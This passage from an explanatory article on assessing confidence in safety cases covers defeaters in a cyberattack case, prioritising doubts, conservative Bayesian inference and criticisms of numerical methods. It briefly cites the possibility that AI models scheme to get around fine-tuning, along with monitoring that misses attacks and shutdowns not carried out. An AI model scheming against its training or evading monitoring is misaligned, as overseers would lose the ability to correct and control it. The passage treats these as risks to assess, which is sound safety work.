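The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was justified. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the answers typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

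This shows that the method is repeatable, but repeated answers can all be wrong in the same way. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate experts. Success on general forecasting questions does not show that the panel can judge whether managers would switch off a profitable system. Some of the defeaters, such as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", are also too vague to check later.

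The validation is even less helpful for the 99.3% that each part of the seven-part case needs. If that figure is well calibrated, about seven in 1,000 such claims are false. A hundred questions are too few to distinguish that error rate from one several times higher, even if the panel had answered 99.3% to every one.

### Choosing which doubt to reduce first

The calculation can also help a safety team decide what to work on. Barrett and colleagues compared two defeaters in the seven-part case. One is that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on the monitoring. The other is that managers have ignored shutdown procedures under pressure.

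Barrett and colleagues suppose that answering the doubt about monitoring would raise the 0.6 to 0.85 and the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Answering the doubt about shutdowns would raise the 0.8 to 0.9 and the total to only 0.20. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the guarantee would stay at zero in both cases, but the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 for monitoring and to 1.4 for shutdowns, so answering the doubt about monitoring would still be the larger improvement.

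They recommend first investigating any defeater that threatens the logic of the argument, and then those that would force the biggest redesign, so that the team doesn't waste work on parts it will have to replace. They rank the rest by a score. It adds the probability that the defeater is justified to the gain in confidence from answering it, and divides the result by the effort required, on a scale from 0 to 1:

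| Defeater | Probability that it is justified | Gain if answered | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers ignore shutdown procedures | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The gain has almost no effect on this score because it is at most about a tenth of the probability. Raising the effort for the first defeater from 0.6 to 1 would reverse the order. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights they choose.

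*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) recommends a simpler check. The assessor varies one input at a time from its lowest plausible value to its highest and notes how much the conclusion changes. She can then collect more evidence about the inputs that affect it most.

### When claims back each other up

Both ways of combining the figures treat every claim as essential, so adding a claim can only lower the result. This makes little sense when two claims are alternative grounds for the same conclusion. Guiochet and colleagues consider a system that engineers have both tested and verified mathematically. If either is enough to show the system is fit for use, and an assessor has confidence of 0.75 in one and 0.5 in the other, their formula gives a combined confidence of 0.875, while multiplying would give 0.375 and adding the doubts would give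 0.25.

The 0.875 depends on the tests and the proof being independent. If they might share a mistake, such as a wrong specification, the assessor can be sure only of the higher of their two separate figures, 0.75.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use. They found that both make confidence in the top claim very low and almost entirely ignore how the argument works. In their new method, the assessor first decides how the supports for a claim are related, such as whether they cover different circumstances or address the same circumstances in different ways, and then uses a formula suited to that relationship. This can give a thorough case credit for redundancy, but the assessor has to judge how much the supports really differ.

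### Conservative Bayesian inference

When a system can run many times before anyone depends on it, its record can replace some of the judgement. But as with the X-ray contrast agent, the answer depends on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains the procedure, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can support. The method then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs on the evidence and reports the least favourable result.

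Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that some software fails at most once in 10,000 runs. She has no opinion about how the other 10% is distributed. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n runs without a failure, that the software fails at most once in 1,000 runs.

In the worst case, good software is only just good enough to meet her belief, since a higher failure rate makes a clean record less likely. Bad software is only just over the limit of one in 1,000, since that gives it the best chance of passing unnoticed. Her guaranteed confidence is therefore:

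0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

| Runs without a failure | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% |

After 3,000 clean runs, she has the confidence that each part of the cyberattack case needed. If she had started only 50% sure, the same record would guarantee at least 93.7% confidence.

The method can also show that a belief is too weak for testing to strengthen. Suppose she had said only that she was 90% sure the software met the limit of one failure in 1,000. In the worst case, good software would be exactly at the limit and bad software just above it. Both would be equally likely to pass any number of tests, so passing more tests would never raise her guaranteed confidence above 90%.

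The worst case is different when the question is whether the software will keep working. Suppose she is 90% sure that the software has no faults at all, and it has run for a month without failing. Very faulty software would probably have failed already, and nearly perfect software would probably keep working. The worst case is therefore a failure rate in between, one that would give faulty software about a 49% chance of surviving the first month. Even then, the chance that the software survives a second month of equal use is at least 97.4%. After ten months without failure, the chance that it survives an eleventh is at least 99.6%.

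Bishop and colleagues use guarantees of this kind to plan the staged release of self-driving vehicles, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). The operator limits the risk at first, and safe driving tightens the guarantee for later periods. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that an assessor who reuses the worst prior from one question to answer another will be too optimistic. The worst prior for the second question gives the lowest possible answer to it, so any other prior gives an answer at least as high.

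These examples assume that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives limits for assessors who doubt that runs are independent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) relaxes the assumption of constant conditions for self-driving vehicles. In its example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence, and 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting raise this to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 from an earlier setting raises it to about 89.9%. The example assumes that the new setting is probably no worse than the earlier one, because adverse scenarios are rarer there. More data from the earlier setting would eventually stop raising the assessor's confidence.

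A developer could apply conservative Bayesian inference to one step of a larger argument. Three thousand successful drills might establish that a shutdown mechanism works, but they would not show that managers would use it when doing so cost them money. The method is also of little direct help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Objections to the numbers

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods of calculating confidence in safety cases. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then looked for similar cases that gave implausible results. They list counterexamples for nine of the twelve, although Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper describes all twelve as failing.

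One of the methods sets confidence in each parent claim to a weighted average of confidence in the claims below it. In its inventors' example, confidence that a computation is correct is the average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof about the software. But if the proof is certainly right and the specification certainly wrong, equal weights give a confidence of 0.5 in software that does the wrong thing.

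A counterexample shows that a method can fail but doesn't show how often. Graydon and Holloway's more serious complaint is that the methods' inventors usually offered one plausible example instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They think quantitative methods need such testing before anyone uses them to help approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their 2025 method avoids the counterexamples, but that is a much easier test to pass. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

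Another objection is that the calculation covers only the claims somebody thought to include. If nobody had thought of possible delays between the three activities in the cyberattack case, that side-claim would have been missing and the product would have risen from 0.17 to 0.22. A careless case can therefore score higher than a thorough one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the figures by hand to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues found such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. Requiring a side-claim that the list is complete makes the problem visible, but the fault-tree experiment suggests that people will still be too confident in that side-claim.

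Critics also object that the numbers look more precise than they are. If each of the seven figures in the cyberattack case could be 0.05 too high or too low, the product could be from 0.11 to 0.27. Bloomfield and Rushby give the Shuttle managers' estimates as an example of false precision, but words can mislead as well. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the people involved took a "fair chance" of success to mean different things, which contributed to the failure.

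Defenders of the numbers mostly don't claim that the total is accurate. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the same approach, states that assessors should not base overall decisions on the calculated doubt, but can use it to track an argument's strong and weak parts. In the cyberattack case, errors of up to 0.05 change the total by more than a factor of two but leave no other part less certain than the evidence for monitoring, so the team would still know which of its listed doubts to examine first.

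### Putting the probability inside the claim

When a safety case needs a probability as its conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing that probability into the top claim and arguing for it directly, instead of claiming that the system is safe and then calculating confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues think this might help with AI, because an assessor may be more confident in a modest claim about the probability of harm than in a claim that there is no risk.

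*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial case of this kind for a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The case supports a decision about funding further work, rather than arguing that the agent is ready to use. It indicates that a full case would be possible once the company had installed the planned controls and collected the evidence.

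This was a trial of a method, so it does not show whether AI developers quantify confidence in their own models' safety cases. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how developers should assess that confidence.

Nobody could confirm RobotCorp's figure by watching the agent, because by the rule of three that would take about 30,000 three-month periods without harm. The figure would have to rest on the argument. If a reviewer thought there was a 5% chance that the argument was unsound, then as far as they could tell the risk could be as high as about 5%, which is 500 times RobotCorp's figure.
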